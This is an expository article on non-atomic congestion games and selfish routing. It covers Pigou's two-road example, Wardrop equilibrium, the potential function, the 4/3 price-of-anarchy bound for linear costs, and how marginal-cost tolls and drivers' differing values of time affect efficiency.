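# Non-atomic congestion games and the price of anarchy: selfish routing with linear costs

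## The game: many small players sharing congested resources

A non-atomic congestion game is a model from game theory in which a very large number of players choose among shared resources, and the cost of using each resource rises as more players use it. "Non-atomic" means that each player is too small to change the cost of any resource alone. The standard example is drivers choosing between roads, but the model also applies to data packets crossing a communication network and animals spreading out over feeding grounds.

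Researchers use the model mainly to compare two outcomes. At an equilibrium, no player can lower their own cost by switching. At a social optimum, the total cost to all players is as small as possible. The two usually differ, and the price of anarchy is the total cost at equilibrium divided by the total cost at the optimum. The best-known result about this ratio is for linear costs, which rise in a straight line with use. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that with such costs the ratio is never more than 4/3.

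### Pigou's two roads

The smallest game that reaches 4/3 goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou and has two roads from the same start to the same destination. The wide road never gets congested and always costs 1 (one hour, say). The narrow road costs x, where x is the amount of traffic on it. Total traffic is 1 unit, which can stand for any number of cars, so x is also the fraction of drivers who take the narrow road.

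The wide road has a cost of 1 per driver. The narrow road has a cost of x, which is less than 1 as long as anyone is still on the wide road. Drivers therefore switch until all the traffic is on the narrow road, where the cost is now also 1. At that point nobody can do better by moving, and the total cost is 1 × 1 = 1.

Now suppose that somebody could assign drivers to roads. With x on the narrow road and 1 − x on the wide one, the total cost is

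x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1 = (x − 1/2)² + 3/4.

This is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half the drivers then take half an hour and the other half take an hour. Compared with the equilibrium, nobody is worse off and half the drivers save half an hour. But the even split does not last if drivers are free to choose, because any driver on the wide road could halve their travel time by switching. The equilibrium cost is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3 times the optimal cost.

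The waste arises because drivers have no reason to consider the delay they cause others. When x is close to 1, a driver who moves to the narrow road saves almost no time herself but slightly lengthens the trip of everyone already on it.

### The general game

Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, define the game on a finite set of resources, which need not be roads. The players are divided into populations. Population i has a size dᵢ > 0, called its demand, and a list of available strategies. Each strategy is a set of resources, and a player who chooses it uses every resource in the set and incurs the cost of each. If the same set appears on two populations' lists, it counts as two separate strategies.

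A flow f records how much of each population plays each strategy. It assigns an amount fₛ ≥ 0 to every strategy s, and the amounts on population i's list have to add up to dᵢ. Demand is thus fixed, and nobody stays at home because the traffic is bad. The flow determines the load on each resource e:

xₑ = the sum of fₛ over all strategies s that contain e.

Each resource has a cost function cₑ (many papers call it a latency function), and every user of the resource bears the cost cₑ(xₑ). The function must be non-negative, continuous and non-decreasing, so that extra load never makes a resource cheaper. There are no hard limits on capacity, though a steeply rising cost can do much the same work. A player who chooses strategy s pays

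cₛ(f) = the sum of cₑ(xₑ) over all resources e in s.

The social cost C(f) is what all players pay together. One can add it up by strategy or by resource:

C(f) = Σₛ fₛ · cₛ(f) = Σₑ xₑ · cₑ(xₑ).

The left-hand sum becomes the right-hand one when we write each cₛ(f) as the sum of its resources' costs and group the terms by resource. The amounts fₛ that multiply cₑ(xₑ) add up to the load xₑ. Proofs mostly use the sum over resources because it depends only on the loads.

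Correa and his co-authors use a somewhat more general model. A strategy may use a resource at a rate other than one, as a lorry takes up more road than a car, and the cost of one resource may depend on the load on another, as the wait at a stop sign depends on traffic in the cross street. The basic model sets all rates to one and makes each resource's cost depend only on its own load.

A routing game is a congestion game in which the resources are the edges of a network and the strategies are paths through it. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) describes it by a directed graph, a list of origin–destination pairs and an amount of traffic for each pair. Each pair is a population whose strategies are the paths from its origin to its destination.

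Take three towns, A, B and C, with one unit of traffic going from A to C and one unit from B to C. Drivers from A can use a direct road that always costs 2. Or they can drive to B, on a road that always costs 1/2, and continue on the road from B to C, whose cost equals its load. Drivers from B have only that last road. If half of the A drivers go through B, the road from B to C carries 1/2 + 1 = 3/2. Added up by strategy, the social cost is

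1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · (1/2 + 3/2) + 1 · 3/2 = 7/2,

and added up by road it is

1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · 1/2 + 3/2 · 3/2 = 7/2.

This flow is also an equilibrium, because both routes from A cost 2 and drivers from B have no alternative. Wardrop's *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952) stated the equilibrium condition for traffic that divides itself among alternative roads. A Wardrop equilibrium is now any flow in which every strategy in use has the lowest cost available to its population at the current loads. Every game of the basic kind has at least one such equilibrium, and if it has several, they all have the same social cost.

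### Why a continuum of players

In mathematics, an atom is an indivisible piece with positive weight, and a non-atomic game has no such pieces among its players. Correa and colleagues represent each population by an interval whose length is the demand. Each player is a point in the interval and has length zero, so loads can change only when a whole stretch of players changes strategy, not when a single player does.

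No real population is like this, but one more car on a motorway that carries thousands an hour changes the journey time by less than any driver could notice, and treating the change as zero makes the mathematics much easier. Roughgarden and Tardos suggest thinking of each player as a car on a highway or a packet in a communication network, and of the equilibrium as a steady state. They think the closest real examples are daily rush-hour commuters and long-running applications on a computer network. This restriction is sensible because the definition of equilibrium leaves out how players find the quickest route, and people who make the same trip every morning have had many chances to look for it.

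Because players are interchangeable and individually negligible, the flow contains all the information that matters, and there is no need to list the players. As Roughgarden points out, a player's cost depends on the chosen path and the traffic along it, not on who the other players are. It also makes little difference whether half the drivers take each road or every driver tosses a coin to choose, since with so many drivers both produce the same loads.

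In an atomic game, by contrast, each player carries a noticeable share of the load. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, gives an atomic version of Pigou's roads with n players. The narrow road's cost equals the number of players on it, and the wide road's cost is always n. With two players, the game has two kinds of equilibrium. If both take the narrow road, each has a cost of 2, for a total of 4, and neither gains by moving because the wide road also costs 2. If they take one road each, their costs are 1 and 2, for a total of 3. The player on the wide road gains nothing by moving because joining the narrow road would raise its cost to 2. This second outcome is also the optimum.

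The even split is not an equilibrium in the non-atomic game, because the narrow road's cost is still 1/2 after any one driver joins it. In the formal definitions, a non-atomic player compares the costs of two strategies at the same loads, while an atomic player compares the current cost of one strategy with the cost of the other after the move.

The difference shrinks as the number of players grows. In Sakos's game with n players, the only equilibria in which nobody randomises have either all n players or all but one on the narrow road, with total costs of n² and n² − n + 1 respectively. Dividing these totals by the number of players and by the wide road's cost gives 1 and 1 − 1/n + 1/n². The second figure is 0.75 for two players, 0.91 for ten and about 0.999 for a thousand, approaching the single non-atomic value of 1.

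More general theorems support the same step. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, cite a proof by Haurie and Marcotte that the equilibrium of a network game with finitely many players converges to a Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players increases. Igal Milchtaich's *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* takes the limit by replacing each player with more and more copies. If the limit game has only one equilibrium, the equilibria of the finite games converge to a single point.

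The continuum model fits poorly when a few players are large, such as when several haulage firms fill a road or one company sends much of a network's traffic. Atomic games can have equilibria with different costs, as the two-player example shows, and with linear costs their price of anarchy can exceed 4/3.

### What "linear" means, and why linear costs

Most papers call a cost linear if it has the form ax + b, with a and b non-negative. The constant b is the cost of using the resource when it is empty, and a is the rate at which the cost rises with load. Both of Pigou's roads have linear costs, with a = 0 and b = 1 for the wide road and a = 1 and b = 0 for the narrow one. The strict term for such functions is "affine", which Roughgarden's 2007 chapter and Correa and colleagues use. Roughgarden and Tardos say "linear", and Sakos uses both words. Other papers use "linear" only for ax. Here,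 a linear cost has the form ax + b, and a proportional cost has the form ax.

Mixing the two up leads to mistakes, because the inefficiency disappears when costs are proportional. Suppose Pigou's roads cost x and 2y, where x and y are their loads and x + y = 1. Drivers spread out until the costs are equal, at x = 2/3 and y = 1/3. The total cost x² + 2y² is smallest at the same split. In every game whose costs are all proportional, the equilibrium likewise minimizes the total cost. An equilibrium can be wasteful only when some resources have a fixed part to their cost and drivers crowd onto others to avoid it.

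Linear costs are not especially realistic. Wardrop assumed that speed falls linearly as traffic increases, which makes the journey time b/(1 − q/p), where q is the added traffic, b is the journey time without it and p is a constant of the road. This time is nearly linear only while q is small, and it grows without limit as q approaches p. Correa and colleagues note that transport engineers usually use polynomials of degree four, and that delays in telecommunications usually come from queues and are not linear either.

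The reasons for studying linear costs are mostly theoretical. They are the simplest costs under which congestion matters, and they include Pigou's example. A finite bound also requires some restriction on the costs, because replacing x on the narrow road with a high enough power of x can make the ratio of equilibrium to optimum as large as one likes. By 2000 there was also earlier work to build on. Roughgarden and Tardos mention several papers that had concentrated on linear costs, including one by Cohen and Horowitz on weights hanging from strings and springs. An ideal spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, so a mechanical network of this kind obeys the same equations as a road network with linear costs.

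### The price of anarchy and the history of the model

The price of anarchy of a game is the social cost of its worst equilibrium divided by the social cost of its optimum. For a class of games, such as all non-atomic congestion games with linear costs, it is the largest value this ratio can take (strictly, the least upper bound).

The game is much older than the price of anarchy. Pigou introduced the two-road example in 1920, in a short, non-numerical passage about carts in the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare*. He wrote that moving a few carts to the other route may be enough "greatly to lessen the trouble of driving those still left". Economists often cite the passage as the origin of congestion charging, but *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) shows that Pigou was arguing that competitive industries with diminishing returns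 produce too much. Frank Knight worked the example out in 1924, with trucks in place of carts, and showed that it did not support Pigou's claim. Pigou left it out of the second and all later editions. McDonald thinks the model may have survived because a widely used collection reprinted Knight's article in 1952. In 1954 the transport economist A. A. Walters used the model in a discussion of road charges.

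Wardrop came to the problem from road engineering. The 1952 paper is mainly about the statistics of speeds, overtaking and delays at traffic lights, with about five pages on alternative routes. It sets out two criteria by which traffic might divide. Either all the routes in use take the same time and no unused route is quicker, or the average journey time is as small as possible. Wardrop thought the equal-times rule "quite a likely one in practice". In a made-up example with three routes, the gain from minimising the average instead was "not very great". For whole networks, Wardrop only suggests that the same criteria could apply.

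Three researchers at the Cowles Commission in Chicago were developing the network theory at the same time. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955) issued *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* as a RAND Corporation report, and Yale University Press published it as a book in 1956. They proved that the equilibrium on a network is the solution of an optimisation problem. According to Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies*, the book had eight favourable reviews, but no reviewer saw how important this result was. More than a decade passed before other researchers took notice. The book contained no method for computing equilibria because the three researchers judged the computers of the day too primitive.

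Game theorists developed the model separately. In 1973 Robert Rosenthal defined congestion games, in which a finite number of players each choose a set of resources, and David Schmeidler introduced games with a continuum of players. Non-atomic congestion games combine Rosenthal's resource sets with Schmeidler's continuum of players.

None of this work measured how bad an equilibrium could be in the worst case. *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) proposed the ratio of the worst equilibrium to the social optimum as a general measure for systems without central control. In its model, which differed considerably from Pigou's, a finite number of users shared parallel links, and the social cost was the expected load on the busiest link. Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy" in 2001, and the abstract of the journal version of *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias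 and Papadimitriou, 2009) also used it.

Roughgarden and Tardos applied the price of anarchy to the traffic model of the 1950s. They presented the 4/3 bound at a computer science conference in November 2000 and published the full paper in 2002. In 2004 they extended their results from road networks to non-atomic congestion games in general.

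## Wardrop equilibrium and the function it minimises

At a Wardrop equilibrium, every player uses a strategy that costs no more than any other strategy open to them at the current loads. In symbols, a feasible flow f is a Wardrop equilibrium if, for any two strategies s and t of the same population,

fₛ > 0 implies cₛ(f) ≤ cₜ(f).

All the strategies that population i uses therefore have the same cost, Lᵢ, and its unused strategies have cost at least Lᵢ. Each of the dᵢ players incurs cost Lᵢ, so the social cost at equilibrium is C(f) = Σᵢ dᵢLᵢ.

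Wardrop wrote that the times on the routes in use are "less than" the time on any unused route. The modern condition also allows equal times. Under the strict condition, Pigou's game would have no equilibrium, because when all the traffic takes the narrow road, the trip takes as long as it would on the empty wide road.

As an example, take two parallel roads with costs 2x + 1 and y + 2, where x and y are their loads, and let the demand be 3. If both roads are in use, their costs must be equal:

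2x + 1 = y + 2, with y = 3 − x.

This gives 3x = 4, so x = 4/3 and y = 5/3. Every driver has a cost of 11/3, and the social cost is 3 · 11/3 = 11. No equilibrium leaves a road empty, because the empty road would have a lower cost than the one in use. The costs would be 2 and 7 if all the traffic took the first road, and 1 and 5 if it all took the second.

When there are several populations, each compares only the strategies available to it. Cominetti (2020), in *Non-Atomic Routing Games*, gives an example in which two populations of size 1 can both use a road whose cost equals its load. The first population's only alternative costs 2, and the second's costs 1.8. At equilibrium, all of the first population and 0.8 of the second take the shared road. Its cost is then 1.8, so the second population is indifferent between its two options, and the first has no reason to switch.

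### Why it is a Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. This takes some care to define for a continuum, where a single player has size zero. Roughgarden and Tardos start with a small block of players instead. Suppose that an amount δ of a population, with 0 < δ ≤ fₛ, moves together from s to t, and call the resulting flow f′. Then f is a Nash equilibrium if no such move pays, that is, if

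cₛ(f) ≤ cₜ(f′) for all such s, t and δ.

The right-hand side includes the congestion that the block itself adds to t. As δ shrinks to zero, the loads under f′ approach those under f. Cost functions are continuous, so cₜ(f′) approaches cₜ(f), and the inequality becomes Wardrop's condition.

The converse holds because costs never fall as load rises. The move adds load to the resources in t but not in s and leaves the load on shared resources unchanged, so cₜ(f′) ≥ cₜ(f). If t cost at least as much as s before the move, then cₜ(f′) ≥ cₛ(f), and the move benefits no one who makes it. Each car in a group that switches routes together gains no more than it would by switching alone.

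In classical game theory, players may also use mixed strategies, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. With few players, this can create new equilibria. Suppose two drivers choose between two identical roads, and each driver's cost is the number of drivers on their road. It is an equilibrium for them to take different roads, each at a cost of 1. It is also an equilibrium for each to choose by tossing a coin. They then take the same road half the time, so each driver's average cost is 1.5.

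If every driver in a continuum tosses a coin to choose between two roads, the loads are the same as if half the drivers took each road. Each driver therefore faces fixed costs and has no reason to give any probability to a road that is not among the lowest-cost ones. This means that every equilibrium in mixed strategies has the same loads as one in which each driver picks a single road, and Roughgarden and Tardos treat the two definitions as essentially equivalent.

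### The variational inequality

Another way to describe the equilibrium is to imagine that costs stop responding to load and stay at the values they have under f. Let x be the loads under f. Then f is a Wardrop equilibrium if and only if

Σₑ cₑ(xₑ) · xₑ ≤ Σₑ cₑ(xₑ) · yₑ

for the loads y of every feasible flow. In words, no other feasible flow would be cheaper in total at these frozen costs. Mathematicians call a condition of this form a variational inequality.

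The proof, which Roughgarden gives for routing games, regroups the right-hand side by strategy. If g is the flow with loads y, the right-hand side equals Σₛ gₛ · cₛ(f), where the costs cₛ(f) do not depend on g. The sum is therefore smallest exactly when every player uses one of the lowest-cost strategies available to their population. So f is a minimiser if and only if it uses only lowest-cost strategies, which is Wardrop's condition.

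In the two-road example, the split x = 2, y = 1 gives the roads costs of 5 and 3, for a total cost of 2 · 5 + 1 · 3 = 13. With those costs held fixed, sending everyone down the second road would give a total of only 9, so the split is not an equilibrium. At equilibrium both roads cost 11/3, and with the costs held fixed there, every way of dividing the traffic gives a total of 11.

Real costs depend on load, so another flow may still have a lower total cost. In Pigou's game both roads cost 1 at equilibrium, and with costs frozen at these values the even split also has a total of 1. Its real total is 3/4, because the narrow road becomes quicker when half the drivers leave. Correa and colleagues prove the 4/3 bound from the variational inequality by limiting how large this difference between frozen and real costs can be.

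Boyce and colleagues trace the inequality to a 1979 paper by Michael Smith. In 1980 Stella Dafermos recognised it as a variational inequality, a tool mathematicians had developed for partial differential equations in mechanics. The inequality also applies when the cost of one road depends on traffic on another, in which case there may be no function for the equilibrium to minimise.

### The potential

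In the basic model, where each resource's cost depends only on its own load, there is such a function. The potential of a flow f with loads x is the sum of the areas under the cost functions up to the current loads:

Φ(f) = Σₑ ∫₀^{xₑ} cₑ(z) dz.

For linear costs cₑ(x) = aₑx + bₑ this becomes

Φ(f) = Σₑ (aₑxₑ²/2 + bₑxₑ).

The potential is the total cost the players would incur if they joined each resource one at a time and each incurred only the cost at the moment of joining. Cominetti notes that it is the continuous counterpart of the function Rosenthal used for games with finitely many players.

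Each term of Φ is the area under the curve cₑ from 0 to xₑ, so it grows at the rate cₑ(xₑ) as the load on e increases. Beckmann and colleagues used this property in the 1950s to prove that a flow is a Wardrop equilibrium if and only if it minimises Φ over all feasible flows.

Suppose first that f minimises Φ and that some players use s. Move a small amount ε of them to another strategy t of the same population. On resources that are in t but not in s, the load rises by ε, and each area grows by about ε · cₑ(xₑ). On resources that are in s but not in t, each area shrinks by about the same expression. Nothing changes on the resources they share, so the total change in Φ is approximately

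ε · (cₜ(f) − cₛ(f)),

with an error that becomes negligible compared with ε. If t were cheaper than s, a small enough move would lower Φ, which is impossible at a minimum. So s costs no more than t, and f is an equilibrium.

Now suppose that f is an equilibrium with loads x, and let g be any other feasible flow, with loads y. If yₑ is larger than xₑ, going from f to g adds a strip to the area for resource e, and the strip is at least cₑ(xₑ) high everywhere because costs never fall with load. If yₑ is smaller, the move removes a strip that is at most cₑ(xₑ) high. In both cases the area changes by at least cₑ(xₑ) · (yₑ − xₑ). Adding up over resources gives

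Φ(g) − Φ(f) ≥ Σₑ cₑ(xₑ) · (yₑ − xₑ) ≥ 0,

where the last step is the variational inequality. No feasible flow has a lower potential than f.

For the two roads with costs 2x + 1 and y + 2, the potential is

Φ = x² + x + y²/2 + 2y.

Substituting y = 3 − x gives

Φ = (3/2)x² − 4x + 21/2 = (3/2)(x − 4/3)² + 47/6.

The minimum is at x = 4/3, the same split that equal costs gave.

Kelly's *The Mathematics of Traffic in Networks* derives the result with Lagrange multipliers, which penalise violations of the constraints in a minimisation problem. The multiplier for each origin–destination pair is its equilibrium travel time, Lᵢ. Lᵢ is therefore also the rate at which the minimum potential rises as the demand of population i grows. *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games over the Multivariate Demand Space* (Wang, Shao and Wu, 2026) proves this for all continuous, non-decreasing costs.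 In the two-road example, raising the demand from 3 to 4 raises the cost per driver from 11/3 to 13/3 and the minimum potential from 47/6 to 71/6. The potential rises by 4, which is the average of the two costs per driver.

The potential also makes equilibria much easier to compute. It is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, so a search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global one. This matters because real problems are large. Cominetti describes a model of Santiago, Chile, with 7,636 road links and 29,000 origin–destination pairs, for which the minimisation has about 220 million variables.

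A standard method for such problems is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which Correa and Stier-Moses say most commercial traffic software uses. It freezes the costs at the current loads and finds the cheapest route for each origin-destination pair. It then moves part of the traffic onto those routes, choosing the share that lowers the potential most, and repeats. It can stop when, at the frozen costs, the current flow costs almost no more than sending all traffic along the cheapest routes.

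### Existence and uniqueness

The potential can be used to prove that an equilibrium exists. In a feasible flow, each fₛ lies between 0 and the demand of its population, and the amounts for each population add up to its demand. These conditions define a closed and bounded set, on which any continuous function reaches a minimum. The potential is continuous, so it has a minimum on this set, and any flow that minimises it is an equilibrium.

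Atomic routing games do not always have an equilibrium without randomisation. Roughgarden gives a small network with two players, one with 1 unit of traffic and one with 2, who must each send all of it along a single path. Whichever paths they choose, at least one would rather switch. Some of the costs in that network are quadratic, but atomic routing games with linear costs always have an equilibrium without randomisation.

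A non-atomic game may have several equilibria, but the cost of each resource is the same in all of them. To prove this, let f and g be equilibria with loads x and y, and let m be the minimum value of Φ. Both flows have potential m. For any λ between 0 and 1, the mixture λf + (1 − λ)g is also feasible. Since Φ is convex, its value at the mixture is at most

λm + (1 − λ)m = m,

and it cannot be less than m. So Φ is constant all the way from f to g.

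Each resource's term in Φ is also convex, because its slope cₑ never decreases. A convex term cannot rise above the straight line between its two end values, so if one term fell below its line, the others could not make up the difference and the sum would be less than m. Every term is therefore a straight line between xₑ and yₑ, so its slope cₑ has the same value at both points.

Cominetti has a shorter proof from the variational inequality. Writing it once for f against g and once for g against f, and adding the two, gives

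Σₑ (cₑ(xₑ) − cₑ(yₑ)) · (yₑ − xₑ) ≥ 0.

But no term of this sum can be positive, since a resource's cost never falls as its load rises. All the terms must therefore be zero, which again means cₑ(xₑ) = cₑ(yₑ).

If resource costs are the same in every equilibrium, so are the costs of strategies, each population's cost Lᵢ and the social cost. Any equilibrium can then serve as the "worst equilibrium" in the definition of the price of anarchy.

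The equilibrium loads are unique if every cost function is strictly increasing, but not in general. For example, if two parallel roads both have constant cost 1, any split of the traffic between them is an equilibrium. Even when the loads are unique, the flow over paths may not be. Suppose a northern and a southern road lead from A to B, and another such pair leads from B to C. Each road's cost equals its load, and one unit of traffic travels from A to C. At equilibrium every road carries 1/2. This happens if half the drivers take the northern road twice and the other half take the southern road twice, but also if a quarter of the drivers take each of the four possible paths.

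Large networks have far more paths than roads, so there is a lot of room for such differences. *Network Models of Route Choice*, an article from the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, mentions practical networks with about 10,000 nodes and links and a billion routes in use. A planner may be able to use the equilibrium condition to predict how busy a bridge will be, but not where the drivers on it are coming from.

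### What the equilibrium assumes about players

The equilibrium requires players to act as if they knew the cost of each of their strategies at the current loads, including those they do not use. They do not need to know the cost functions, the total demand or the other players' aims. Kelly supposes that commuters learn the usual delays from experience, but drivers learn little this way about a road they never take.

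A Wardrop equilibrium does not require anyone to calculate or make a conscious choice. Roughgarden and Tardos credit Eric Friedman with observing that the same equilibrium arises when network software routes data along the path with the least delay. The "players" are then packets, and a routing protocol chooses their paths.

*The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network* (Beckmann and McGuire, 1955) sets out the economic assumptions behind the model. No road user is large enough to affect traffic conditions. Each weighs money, time, the nuisance of congestion and the risk of accidents, and must have consistent preferences, so nobody may prefer route A to B, B to C and C to A. These preferences imply a money value for time and risk, though drivers need not be aware of it.

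They also accept that these values differ from person to person, whereas the basic model gives all users of a resource the same cost. On a toll road, a driver who values an hour at £5 and one who values it at £50 face different costs, and may rank the same two routes differently. Wardrop noted that the state of the roads and the comfort of driving would also influence drivers, but thought these "psychological factors" hard to allow for.

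The model also idealises drivers by assuming that they compare costs exactly. A driver is unlikely to notice a four-second saving or change route for it. Roughgarden and Tardos call it unreasonable to expect perfect precision and define an approximate equilibrium in which players ignore small relative differences. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis*, by Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), includes perception errors and bounded rationality among its alternatives to the standard rule.

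The model is also static. Beckmann and his co-authors wrote that a static equilibrium "may be thought of as somewhat limited" and saw it as describing fairly short periods of constant demand.

The potential falls whenever a small enough group moves to a cheaper strategy, so players may reach the equilibrium through a series of such moves. Some learning rules amount to a gradual descent of this kind. A large group can overshoot the equilibrium and raise the potential. In the two-road example, the split x = 2, y = 1 has a potential of 8.5 and costs of 5 and 3. If all the drivers on the first road switch at once, the costs become 1 and 5 and the potential rises to 10.5.

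### Why the potential is not a measure of welfare

Selfish players end up minimising the potential, but that does not make it a measure of collective good. Kelly writes that traffic behaves as if a central intelligence were directing it towards "a certain (rather strange) objective function", and stresses that this function is not the total delay.

In Pigou's game, the equilibrium has a lower potential than the even split but a higher social cost. When a fraction x of the traffic takes the narrow road, the potential is x²/2 + (1 − x). At the equilibrium, where everyone takes the narrow road, the potential is 1/2 and the social cost is 1. At the even split, the potential is 5/8 and the social cost is 3/4.

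For linear costs the reason is visible in the formulas. A resource with load x contributes

- ax²/2 + bx to the potential, and
- ax² + bx to the social cost.

The potential includes the fixed part of the cost in full but only half of the part due to congestion, so minimising it puts too little weight on congestion. If every b is zero, costs are proportional to traffic and the potential is half the social cost. Both then have the same minimisers, so equilibria are efficient.

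## The social optimum, marginal costs and tolls

A flow that minimises the social cost satisfies a condition much like Wardrop's. Each resource e contributes xₑ · cₑ(xₑ) to the social cost. As its load increases, this contribution grows at the rate

cₑ(xₑ) + xₑ · cₑ′(xₑ),

where cₑ′ is the slope of the cost function. This rate is the marginal cost of the resource. A linear cost ax + b has slope a, so its marginal cost is 2ax + b. The marginal cost of a strategy is the sum of the marginal costs of its resources.

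Suppose that a flow is optimal and that some players use strategy s. If a small amount ε of them moved to t, another strategy of the same population, the social cost would change by approximately

ε · (marginal cost of t − marginal cost of s).

When a flow minimizes the social cost, moving a small amount of it to another strategy cannot lower that cost, so every strategy in use has the lowest marginal cost available to its population. With linear costs, the social cost is a sum of convex terms ax² + bx, so any flow that meets this condition is a global minimum.

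This is Wardrop's condition with marginal costs in place of costs. The optimum is therefore the equilibrium of the game with the same players and resources but costs of 2ax + b. That game's potential gives the same answer, because the area under 2az + b from 0 to x is ax² + bx, which is what the resource contributes to the social cost of the original game.

In Pigou's game the marginal costs are 2x on the narrow road and 1 on the wide one, and they are equal at x = 1/2. For the two roads with costs 2x + 1 and y + 2 and a demand of 3, the condition is

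4x + 1 = 2y + 2, with y = 3 − x,

which gives x = 7/6 and y = 11/6. The social cost is 131/12, or about 10.92, compared with 11 at equilibrium.

The marginal cost 2ax + b is the sum of the ax + b that the driver bears and the ax that she imposes on others, because one more driver delays each of the x already there by a. Selfish players ignore this second part, which Roughgarden and Tardos call the "conscientious" term. At Pigou's equilibrium, the narrow road has a marginal cost of 2 hours, of which the driver bears one and everyone else shares the other.

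### Two consequences for linear costs

Marginal costs give another reason why equilibrium and optimum coincide when every b is zero. The marginal cost 2ax is then twice the cost ax, so the strategies with the lowest cost also have the lowest marginal cost. Roughgarden and Tardos trace the result to work by Dafermos and Sparrow.

Steep costs alone do not cause inefficiency either. If every cost is a multiple of the same power xᵖ, the equilibrium is again optimal, because each marginal cost is p + 1 times the cost.

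The other consequence concerns halving the traffic. Take an equilibrium with loads x and halve the amount of every population on every strategy. The marginal cost of each resource is now

2a · (x/2) + b = ax + b,

which was its cost before the halving. All strategies in use had the lowest cost, so they now have the lowest marginal cost. Half of an equilibrium flow is therefore an optimal flow for half the demand. In the two-road example, the equilibrium loads for a demand of 3 are 4/3 and 5/3. Loads of 2/3 and 5/6 are optimal for a demand of 3/2, and both marginal costs are 11/3, the old equilibrium cost.

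On parallel roads, an optimal planner therefore starts to use each road at half the demand at which selfish drivers would. In Pigou's game, the planner starts using the wide road once demand passes 1/2, while selfish drivers don't use it until demand passes 1. Roughgarden and Tardos also based their original proof of the 4/3 bound on the half-flow fact.

### Tolls

A toll can make drivers take account of the delay they cause. Roughgarden gives the standard result: if f* is an optimal flow with loads xₑ*, charge every user of resource e the toll

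τₑ = xₑ* · cₑ′(xₑ*).

For a linear cost, the toll is axₑ*. At the optimal loads, cost plus toll equals marginal cost, so f* is an equilibrium for drivers who count both the cost and the toll.

In Pigou's game the toll on the narrow road is 1 · 1/2 = 1/2, and the wide road has no toll. The narrow road then costs x + 1/2, which equals 1 when half the drivers take it. The planner has to calculate tolls from the loads at the optimum, not the current ones. Without tolls, the narrow road carries a load of 1 at equilibrium. A toll based on that load would be 1, which would move everyone to the wide road and leave the average journey at an hour.

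Optimal loads generally depend on demand, so a fixed toll may need resetting when demand changes. A toll of ax avoids this problem because it varies with traffic. With linear costs, refunding half the fixed part of every cost also produces the optimum at any demand. Halving every marginal cost does not change which strategies are cheapest, so the optimum is also the equilibrium for costs of ax + b/2. In Pigou's game, the refund means paying drivers 1/2 to take the wide road, which has the same effect on their choices as charging 1/2 on the narrow one.

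The social cost normally leaves tolls out, because a toll moves money from one person to another, while time spent in traffic is lost. With Pigou's toll in place, drivers on the narrow road bear a delay of 1/2 and a toll of 1/2, and those on the wide road bear a delay of 1. Every driver's total is therefore 1, the same as without the toll. The gain of 1/4 in social cost equals the toll revenue, 1/2 · 1/2, so drivers benefit only if they get that revenue back. In the two-road example, a toll of 1/2 on the first road produces the optimum but raises every driver's total, before any refund, from 11/3 to 23/6.

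A toll counts toward the social cost if the money is wasted or if the "toll" is really a delay. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2012), in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, point out that a toll of ax can then double the cost of the optimal flow. When the demand r in Pigou's network is at most 1/2, all drivers take the narrow road with or without the toll, so the toll raises their total cost from r² to 2r². Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga also cite a proof that, with linear costs, marginal-cost tolls never improve on the untolled equilibrium if tolls count, and that no other tolls can achieve more than removing roads would.

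### When players value time differently

So far, one unit of toll has been worth one unit of time to every driver. Suppose instead that a quarter of Pigou's drivers value an hour at £40 and the rest value it at £4. A £2 toll on the narrow road then produces the even split, which minimises the average journey time at 45 minutes. The £40 drivers all pay the toll, and the £4 drivers are indifferent between paying it and travelling for an extra half hour. If a planner instead converted the original half-hour toll into money at the average value of time, £13 an hour, the toll would be £6.50. Only the £40 drivers would then use the narrow road, and the average journey would take nearly 49 minutes.

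This second outcome is better in money terms, however, because the time lost is worth an average of £5.50 per driver, compared with £7.50 for the even split. Different outcomes minimise the total hours lost and the total value of those hours in pounds, so "the social optimum" is ambiguous unless we specify which total to minimise.

A planner who wants to minimise the total cost of travel time in pounds has to weight each driver's delay by that driver's value of time. With a quarter of the traffic on the narrow road, all of them drivers who value their time at £40 an hour, the right toll is 1/4 · £40 = £10. To set it, the planner has to know how much the drivers on the road value their time as well as how many there are. The £40 drivers cut their journey from an hour to 15 minutes, a saving worth £30, which more than covers the toll. The others still travel for an hour and gain only if they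 share in the revenue.

Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, argue that the usual ratio assumes such comparisons between people are valid. The ratio also depends on where the modeller draws the network's boundary. If every driver in Pigou's game first has to cross an access road that always costs 1, nobody's choice changes, but the equilibrium costs 2 and the optimum 7/4, so the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 8/7.

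Their alternative measures each person's saving relative to a reservation cost, the cost at which that person would give up the trip. An access road raises both the actual cost and the reservation cost, so the saving stays the same. The new ratio divides the best achievable welfare by the welfare at the worst equilibrium. How to combine the savings into "welfare" depends on what one is willing to compare:

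- If a unit of saving means the same for everyone, the planner can add the savings up, or look only at the person who saves least.
- If each person's costs have their own arbitrary scale, the planner should multiply the savings. Rescaling one person's savings then changes both products by the same factor and leaves the ratio alone.

Whether a toll appears to help can depend on how travellers' savings are combined. In an example with two travellers, a toll of 4 raises the ratio from 1.055 to 1.086 when savings are added, lowers it from 1.134 to 1.057 when they are multiplied, and leaves it at 1.143 when only the worst-off traveller counts.

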